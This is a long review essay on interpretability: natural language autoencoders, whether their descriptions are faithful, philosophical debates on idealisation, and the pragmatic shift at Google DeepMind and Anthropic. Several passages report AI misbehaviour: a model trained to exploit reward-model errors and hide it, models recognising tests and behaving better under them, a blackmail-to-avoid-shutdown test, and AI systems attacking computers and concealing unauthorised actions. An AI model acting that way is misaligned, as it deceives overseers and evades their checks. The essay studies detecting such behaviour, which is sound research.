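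One of their examples shows how both can be true. The text gives the real name of a performer called Jonn Hart. The description correctly refers to someone's "real" name but supplies several invented ones. A reader of the description could guess the passage's topic but would be wrong about who the performer is.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, but when Lek and colleagues trained NLAs on three open models, false claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Lek and colleagues used different models and a different judge, so the results don't directly conflict. Neither result gives reason to expect that further training of this kind will make the descriptions true.

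### Starting from false descriptions

In a July 2026 test that Lek and colleagues cite, researchers changed the guesses used for the warm start. They trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code and 20,000 documents. One version started from ordinary guesses. For the other, they told Claude to write false statements related to the text.

They then took 1,000 new texts and had Claude Opus 4.8 split each description into claims. They told it to score each claim leniently, from 0 (false) to 1 (true). They called the average score plausibility, which here means how true the description is of the text, not how convincing people find it.

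| Warm start | Final FVE | Plausibility after warm start | Final plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary guesses | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second NLA reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3 per cent of its text was implausible. The first NLA's explanations became less accurate as its reconstructions improved.

The researchers note that Qwen2.5-7B is small and fairly old, and that they used little data. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made far more accurate claims despite a lower FVE of 0.61. The researchers also had no record of the network's real computation to compare the descriptions with, so they could judge only whether the claims fitted the text.

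The false descriptions still contained some true information. Claude usually quoted the last word of the text correctly even when told to make everything up. An NLA warm-started on only the final paragraph of each guess, the one about the last word, reached an FVE of 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the text in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

Training did remove statements that carried no information. In another version, every guess ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed", which disappeared from the descriptions within 100 updates. A fixed sentence takes up space without helping the reconstructor tell activations apart, whereas a false name can help if the verbaliser uses it consistently.

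Researchers disagree about how much such details matter to the score. Dingeto changed one claim at a time in descriptions from a public NLA and detected an effect on reconstruction for only about 2 per cent of specific claims, though the test probably missed some effects. Another researcher, working with Qwen 3.6-27B, replaced all the names, numbers and quotations in a description at once. This lowered the FVE by 0.22, while changing the topics and style lowered it by only 0.07. Both results could hold if the details overlap, so that the reconstructor can compensate for losing one of them but not all of them. Backup heads in GPT-2 compensate in a similar way when researchers ablate one head at a time.

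### Rewarding accuracy

The same researcher added a second term to the reward, the share of names and numbers in a description that also occur in the original text. If a description mentions "Jake" and "17" and the text contains only "Jake", the term is 0.5. Over 800 further training steps, the term's average rose from 0.12 to 0.42, while the FVE rose from 0.413 to 0.419. At least in this model, good reconstruction did not require the false details.

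The new term checks only whether the strings match, so a false claim about Jake still gets full credit. It also rewards agreement with the text rather than with the activation. A name may occur in the text without leaving a trace in the activation, and Lek and colleagues warn that supervision from the text could bias descriptions away from what the activation contains. The term also doesn't test claims about what the network is doing. Dingeto instead rewarded the verbaliser for claims that the reconstruction depended on. The reward rose mainly because the verbaliser reorganised its sentences, and a separate test showed no improvement in the claims.

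Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that rules out north and south is informative, but the average of east and west is zero, so the description doesn't help a reconstructor that has to give one best guess. In their method, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor also receives a noisy copy of the activation and uses the description to remove the noise. If the noisy copy points north-east, the description rules out north and leaves east, and the verbaliser gets credit for the description.

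With Flow-NLA, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84 to 72 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 78 to 61 per cent for Gemma 3 12B. The descriptions remained about as informative. Lek and colleagues caution that the richer reward does not guarantee that descriptions agree with the text or are mechanistically faithful.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the problem would remain even if every checkable detail were correct. They imagine a description with two halves. The first links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", which identifies it. The second says that the model is choosing to break bad news gently, which characterises the activation by making a claim about its role in the computation. If the first half is enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the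 activation, deleting the second does not lower the score. A false account of the activation's role would score as well as a true one if its wording led to the same reconstruction.

Denamganaï's experiments support the distinction. Monitors, which were either language models or scoring methods, had to choose the true account of a conversation from several candidates. A score of 0 means a monitor did no better than it did with evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100 per cent means perfect ranking. With Qwen2.5-7B, monitors scored 58 to 74 per cent when the false accounts described other conversations. When the false accounts changed only one or two claims, a language model reading the descriptions scored 12 per cent with Qwen and about 25 per cent with Gemma 3 12B. The same language model scored at least 92 per cent when it read the conversation itself.

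In another of these experiments, Denamganaï put hints into multiple-choice questions and reran the network without them to find out when a hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect this from the activation, so the information was there, but the verbaliser's descriptions never mentioned the hint.

In the rabbit and reward experiments, editing the text changed what the model did. Šekrst and Geld reply that this does not refute their argument, because the edited word moved the reconstruction to a different activation. They add that the researchers learned about its role by steering the model and watching the output, not from the reconstruction score. Their reply is correct, so a claim from an NLA can have the same kind of support as the Texas step in the Dallas example, but only from an intervention.

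How much support it gets depends on the claim. Adding a "mouse" direction could make a model write about a mouse even if it had planned nothing, so a stricter test of the plan would remove the "rabbit" content without replacing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tried replacing the whole activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer where earlier work had located the planning.

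In the number experiment, Šekrst and Geld accept that the state affects the choice, but not that it must be a belief. The state could equally be a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain outputs, and all of these would respond to steering in the same way. By the question-relative standard, the description is good enough for someone asking whether information about the reward influences the answer, but it doesn't settle whether the model has a belief about the reward.

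Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the two kinds of claim separately and testing the characterising ones by a similar method. A researcher would edit the claim and rebuild the activation. If the reconstruction doesn't change, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does change, the researcher can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. They also want more checking when acting on a mistake would do more harm.

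This check is harder to apply to evaluation awareness, where a model represents that it is being tested without saying so. According to Anthropic, descriptions showed signs of such awareness on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks, but in less than 1 per cent of real conversations on Claude's website. The measure also tended to fall when researchers made test prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld object that a state tracking only artificial formatting would behave the same way.

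Their objection is weaker against a further test, in which researchers steered the model with the difference between a prompt stating that it was being tested and a matched prompt without that statement. The measure rose and fell as expected, which is evidence that the descriptions respond to the idea of a test and not only to formatting, but it doesn't show that this idea guided the model's behaviour.

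### Do false descriptions lead investigators to real faults?

A mostly false description can meet the usefulness standard. The descriptions of the Russian reply gave the researchers a reason to look for mistranslated training data, and the data confirmed the suspicion independently of the NLA. But an investigator might have had the same idea without the tool, so a fair test has to compare investigators with and without the tool.

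Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made such a comparison with a version of Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit known errors in a reward model and to hide that it was doing so. An automated investigator had to find this motive without access to the training data. It succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with an NLA, and less than 3 per cent of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. The result depended on the layer, since explanations from NLAs for a later layer mentioned individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

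Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such benefit for behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When they renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. For many cases like this, Claude Opus 4.8 had to predict whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It did no better with an NLA than with the transcript alone, and sparse autoencoders didn't help either.

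The descriptions usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the descriptions explicitly stated the causal link in only 0.6 per cent of cases. We would expect this from Šekrst and Geld's argument.

Karvonen and colleagues think the two results differ because a planted motive shows up as a topic absent from the prompt, which is easy to notice. The cause of an ordinary behaviour is often already in the prompt, and it is hard to know which part matters. They also re-examined four published NLA case studies, including the rhyme and the Russian reply, and Opus could guess the cause in each from a short description of the behaviour. This doesn't show that investigators would have pursued the right guess first, but it weakens the case studies as evidence that the NLA was needed.

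Anyone who uses an NLA to generate hypotheses needs to test each one without relying on the description, for example by searching the training data, editing the prompt or intervening on the network. They should also compare the NLA's descriptions with ones that a language model writes from the text alone. One experiment reportedly found that text-only descriptions allow about as good a reconstruction as those from a verbaliser that sees the activation. The effort spent on false leads matters too. If one suggestion in ten is right and each takes an hour to check, finding a serious fault takes about ten hours, which is quick, but the same success rate may be useless if each check means retraining a large model.

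If an NLA's descriptions do not mention a problem, that is only weak evidence that there is none. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, a model had the chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The NLA detected awareness of the test less often than the model openly expressed it. The researchers had sampled only 50 positions from responses thousands of words long, but even the descriptions at positions right next to the model's open remarks about being tested did not mention this awareness.

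## Does understanding require true explanations?

The descriptions that led Anthropic's researchers to the mistranslated training data were useful, even though such descriptions contain many false statements. That may be enough for someone who only wants the fault fixed, but understanding the model also requires knowing which statements are true. Philosophers of science have long disagreed about whether understanding requires truth, and a similar disagreement now affects which projects interpretability teams take on.

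### The realist position

Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that networks already contain explanations of their own behaviour, which researchers can extract. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A network that does well on new inputs has learned regularities from its training data, because memorised answers would not help it there.
2. These regularities exist in the network as internal structure: representations of the input, and computations that turn them into an output.
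3. A description of this structure explains why the network behaves as it does. They call the ideal description the "ur-explanation".
4. A researcher's explanation can match the ur-explanation more or less closely.

Mechanistic faithfulness, which they define layer by layer, is the degree of this match, so they conclude that it is well defined.

They use "structure" to mean that a shorter description exists. A record of a pendulum's position over an hour may fill a long table, but one equation and the starting conditions reproduce all of it. A table of random numbers has no shorter description. But brevity is not enough for understanding, since a compressed file is shorter than the original and no easier to understand.

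One could object that step 4 assumes there is one structure to match, when exhaustive searches of tiny networks have found thousands of interpretations that fit equally well. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that the ur-explanation is unique, and a realist can add that it covers every working pathway. These replies save the definition if the permitted alignment maps are limited, but they don't help a researcher who has two candidate explanations and no experiment to separate them.

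Even a unique and well-defined explanation might be too complicated for anyone to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore need a further assumption, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, that people can understand the algorithms that generalising networks learn. They offer it as a conjecture and argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without it. They also accept that some networks may rely on memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb, in which case the true explanation may not be very interesting.

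### Studying a network like an organism

Kästner and Crook argue in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers can't predict how a system will behave on new inputs unless they know its functional organisation, meaning which internal parts matter and how they work together. A system in use will meet untested inputs, because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Methods such as LIME explain one decision at a time, and even many such explanations together do not show how the system works as a whole.

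Their example is CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. If someone sticks a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this. A saliency map could show that the label mattered, but not why CLIP relied on it more than on the fruit. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

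Kästner and Crook recommend the methods biologists use on organisms: break a function down into simpler ones, find the part that performs each, and then try to rebuild the whole. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues did this for a group of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves:

1. They generated feature visualisations for the neurons in the first five layers and sorted the neurons into families, such as lines and curves.
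2. They followed the connections back from the curve neurons and found that early neurons detect simple edges, later ones combine these into lines, and lines combine into curves.
3. They checked the responses on photographs. The neurons might still have been detecting a few particular curved objects, so the researchers also used artificial curves. The neurons responded whatever the colour and whether or not the shape was filled in.
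4. One of the researchers set the weights of a new network by hand, following the same plan. It responded to the same images in much the same way as the original.

The original circuit has about 50,000 parameters, but a few sentences describe its algorithm. The rebuilt circuit is also an idealised target, a cleaner network for which the description is exactly true. Its similarity to the original in responses would be weak evidence on its own, because two different sorting networks can give the same outputs. The similarity is more convincing because the researchers took the plan for the rebuilt circuit from the original's weights.

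Critics doubt that this can work for a model such as GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters. Kästner and Crook reply that nobody has to examine every parameter, because the same patterns recur in many places and an abstract description is often enough. If researchers lack the concepts they need, they can invent new ones, as biologists have. Critics also complain that new models arrive faster than anyone can study them. Kästner and Crook answer that findings may transfer between similar models, and that delaying the use of AI where the stakes are high could be good.

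These replies make success plausible for parts of a large model rather than for the whole. For example, researchers could predict CLIP's mistake from a fact about one kind of neuron, without a complete account of the model. The case therefore supports mechanistic knowledge more strongly than it supports the holistic understanding that Kästner and Crook ask for.

### How readable are networks?

Nick Cammarata, who worked on the curve circuit and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, is much more optimistic. Many researchers use sparse autoencoders and transcoders because single neurons seem to respond to unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that these researchers misread the evidence and can study the neurons directly.

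Cammarata attributes most of the apparent muddle to neurons whose role expands step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think it detected two unrelated things. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata says a well-known neuron responds to both cats and cars because they share a V shape.

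Cammarata also reports that almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but that 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret in versions with a better architecture and the same size and training data. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It found one main function for about 90 per cent of them and two related functions for 7 per cent, and left 2 to 4 per cent unexplained. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

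If this is right, researchers have less need for surrogates that might compute things differently from the network. But Cammarata calls it a working hypothesis and acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of leading models.

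Cammarata's 90 per cent and Hilton's 0.01 per cent can both be roughly right, because they measure different things. A person can know what each neuron responds to and still not know how the neurons interact. The audit therefore supports one part of Ayonrinde and Jaburi's optimism, which is that representations are readable. It provides much less evidence about whether people can follow the computations that use them.

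### Understanding through falsehood

The philosopher Catherine Elgin thinks that falsehoods play a central part in scientific understanding, and that philosophers should stop treating truth as the condition for it. Potochnik (2026), in *Abandoning Veritism*, develops a similar view. Veritism is the position that an explanation has to be true, or at least approximately true. Potochnik's case against it has three premises:

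1. A successful explanation has to give understanding to the people who want it, as well as being accurate enough.
2. Most things have so many causes that an accurate account of all of them would hide the pattern people are looking for.
3. A false assumption can bring out the pattern by treating a complicated factor as simple.

For Potochnik, the assumption that gas particles exert no forces on one another helps people understand because it is false. This applies only to individual assumptions. The gas law as a whole should be approximately right about real gases, even though that assumption need not be.

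One example Potochnik gives is using game theory to explain why bacteria cooperate. The model assumes that a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, which is false because organisms inherit traits through genes. Adding the real genetics of one species would make the model more accurate about that species, but it would no longer show what bacteria have in common with governments that cooperate for mutual benefit.

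Philosophers on the other side accept that idealisations are valuable but deny that the false parts explain anything. Christopher Pincock holds that a genuine explanation consists only of true statements, and that idealisations contribute in some other way. Insa Lawler holds that they make understanding possible without being part of it. Kareem Khalifa compares them to scaffolding that helps people reach an approximately true explanation. Michael Strevens also belongs on this side, since he holds that an idealisation marks the factors that make no difference. In the gas law, one can replace "particles exert no forces on one another" with "the forces are too weak at this density to affect the pressure noticeably". The new sentence is true, and it seems to explain just as much.

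Potochnik replies that a false assumption is often more than scaffolding. The game-theory model can't leave inheritance out, because it needs some rule for how strategies spread. The rule it uses is false, but it indicates that the real system of inheritance doesn't stop the pattern from appearing. This reply concedes a good deal to Strevens, however, because that finding is a truth about difference-makers of the kind he has in mind.

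### Who has to make the case?

Potochnik's main argument is about the burden of proof. Philosophers usually treat veritism as the obvious view, to be given up only under pressure. She thinks that its defenders should have to show why it matters, because it leaves three features of science unexplained:

- Scientists keep using idealised explanations when more accurate ones are available. They still explain the pressure in a tank with the ideal gas law.
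- They keep several accounts of the same thing. One biologist explains cooperation with game theory, and another explains it with population genetics.
- Explanations depend on what the researchers want to know. After a wildfire in North America, mountain bluebirds settle first and the more aggressive western bluebirds later displace them. One can ask why western bluebirds arrive, why only some of them do, or why they are aggressive, and each question calls for different simplifications.

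All three are awkward for anyone who thinks that science should always move towards the most accurate account available. They are less awkward for someone who requires only that the answer to a question be true, since different questions have different true answers. Potochnik claims only that philosophers learn more by giving up veritism, not that it is impossible to defend. She agrees that explanations must meet some requirement of accuracy.

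In practice, the two sides would ask for much the same evidence about a neural network. For example, the cosine formula for modular addition describes perfect waves, while the network's waves are only approximate. Potochnik would want to know that the network fits the pattern closely enough, and Strevens that the irregularities make no difference to the answer. They would differ mainly in how they describe the formula's success, and perhaps in how eager they would be to replace it with a more detailed account.

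Potochnik's defence of idealisation also doesn't extend to falsehoods that nobody has noticed. Her examples are assumptions that scientists chose while knowing them to be false. Physicists know that gas particles attract one another, and biologists know about genes. But nobody decided to leave out the step that the cross-layer transcoder skipped in the XOR experiment, and a reader can't learn which factors are unimportant from an omission that nobody has noticed.

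### The pragmatic turn at two laboratories

In December 2025 Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach of working directly on problems that matter for the safe development of advanced AI. The team measures progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which stand in for a goal they can't yet test.

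The team's experience with sparse autoencoders was one reason for the change. It spent the first half of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately with fewer active features. Those scores improved, but the team couldn't say what an improvement meant or what level of error would be good enough. It learned much more from tasks. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says the autoencoders were good for finding unexpected hypotheses about a model, but did worse than linear probes and simple steering at detecting or changing a concept researchers already had in mind.

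Another reason was the success of a very simple method. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of bad behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0 per cent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers took the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted that direction while the model ran. The rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. The researchers were able to show that the tests had understated the rate of bad behaviour without having an account of the circuits involved.

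Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly at a full account of a network's mechanisms. It now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey gives two practical reasons:

- Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their outputs may become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.
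- Claude and other AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out what caused such behaviour, and to explain it to the public.

Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its activations into text is proving tractable. Monitors based on such tools already run in Anthropic's products, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

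### Does the pragmatic turn abandon truth?

These announcements are about which research to do, and neither team claims that a false explanation is as good as a true one. Nanda wants findings that are both "true and useful", and values proxy tasks partly because researchers easily fool themselves. On this view, tasks test explanations. If researchers think they have found how a model represents something, they should be able to use that knowledge.

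Lindsey's second reason depends on truth even more directly, because an investigator who wants to know why a model attacked a computer system needs the actual cause. A false explanation that satisfied the public would be worse than no explanation. Both teams have therefore given up completeness more than faithfulness, and much of their work fits the question-relative standard better than the usefulness standard.

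The main worry about the pragmatic approach is that success on today's tasks may be poor evidence of success on unfamiliar inputs. Yogesh argues in the blog essay *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers have to choose between understanding the machine and improving a metric. In the Sonnet experiment, for example, the model behaved badly more often once the researchers had subtracted the test direction. But treating 8 per cent as the rate for real users means assuming that the subtraction removed all awareness of the test and changed nothing else. The Google DeepMind team itself describes the repair as partial.

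Kästner and Crook would say that only knowledge of the mechanism can close this gap. The evidence is mixed. Nanda's team had expected a classifier built from a few readable autoencoder features to work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. This result is evidence against the assumption that readable explanations are automatically more reliable. It is weaker evidence against Kästner and Crook, because readable features needn't be the ones the network uses, and a classifier built from them doesn't describe a mechanism.

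Researchers can also include unfamiliar inputs in the proxy task, for example by building a monitor on one kind of conversation and scoring it on another. This only tests changes they have thought of. Knowing the mechanism gives them at least some basis for guessing what will happen under other changes, as it did with the labelled apple.

In a discussion of the team's post, one commenter objected that nobody could have predicted the practical benefits of Newton's or Darwin's work, and that demanding such benefits within ten years would have discouraged both men. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. The team tries to allow for both views by encouraging researchers to follow their curiosity, but to check after about two weeks whether an objective task confirms that they have found anything. It also doesn't claim that complete reverse-engineering is useless or that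 others should stop attempting it.

### From the network to the world

Scientists also use explanations of networks to learn about the things the networks predict, such as diseases. Oh and Jin argue that this requires a further step, even when the explanation is perfectly faithful to the network. In their chain from explanation to network to phenomenon, checking the first link gives only a description of the network, and checking the second gives only a reason to trust its predictions, so neither check shows how the phenomenon works.

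They support this with three cases, ordered by how closely the network agrees with the world, from least to most. In the first, researchers trained networks to detect Covid-19 from chest X-rays. Saliency maps showed that the networks relied partly on the edges of the images and on the markers radiographers use to tell left from right. Swapping the marker between a positive and a negative image changed the output far more than swapping a random patch of the same size, so the maps were faithful on this point. The markers helped only because the positive and negative images came from different sources. At new hospitals, the networks lost about half their performance.

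In the second case, the misleading clue always predicts correctly. Suppose that in every hospital anyone can test, radiographers position sick patients differently from healthy ones. A network that relies on the lungs and one that relies on the patient's position will make identical predictions, so no amount of ordinary data will distinguish them.

| Patient | Network that reads the lungs | Network that reads the position |
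|---|---|---|
| Sick, in the usual position for sick patients | Sick | Sick |
| Healthy, in the usual position for healthy patients | Healthy | Healthy |
| Sick, in the usual position for healthy patients | Sick | Healthy |

Only the patient in the last row would settle the question. To get such a case, a researcher has to edit an image or find a ward that puts every patient in the same position. Both require already knowing something about the disease or the hospital.

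In the third case, the network is right about every possible input and uses no misleading clues, but its method may still differ from a person's. For example, a network that adds by rotating around a circle gives the same answers as a person who adds two numbers and subtracts 113 if the total is 113 or more. Even a perfect description of how the network adds would be false if applied to the person.

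One reply is to build known causes into the network, so that it must go through the same steps as the phenomenon. Oh and Jin accept that an explanation of such a network can also be true of the world. But the scientist supplied that knowledge rather than discovering it by explaining the network. The network may also carry out each prescribed step by its own method.

### How possibly and how actually

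Oh and Jin use a distinction from Sullivan's earlier work to separate two conclusions a scientist might draw. A how-actually explanation identifies what produces a phenomenon, while a how-possibly explanation identifies something that could produce it. On the strong reading of the chain, a faithful explanation of an accurate network gives a how-actually explanation of the world. On the weak reading, it gives only a how-possibly explanation, or a hypothesis worth testing.

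They reject the strong reading unless the scientist has other evidence. They accept the weak reading but say it also needs outside support. A saliency map alone doesn't distinguish a cloudy patch in the lung from a marker in the corner of the image. The patch is a serious hypothesis because radiologists already know that infections can cloud the lungs.

Their argument for this is a little too strong. They reason that reliability and faithfulness can't justify a belief about the world, since both could be perfect while the belief was false. But the same is true of most scientific evidence, which makes a conclusion more likely without guaranteeing it. If accurate networks usually worked like the things they model, a faithful explanation of a network would be decent evidence about the thing it models. Whether they usually do is an empirical question, though, and Oh and Jin follow Sullivan in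 thinking that networks often rely on correlations very different from the real causes. So their practical conclusion holds even if their reasoning is too strict.

This limits what even the most realist interpretability can offer science. Suppose researchers fully reverse-engineered a network that predicts which patients will respond to a drug, and found that it relies on a particular protein. By the strict standard, that would be an excellent explanation of the network. To find out whether the protein affects the response, they would still have to change its level in cells or patients and see what happens.
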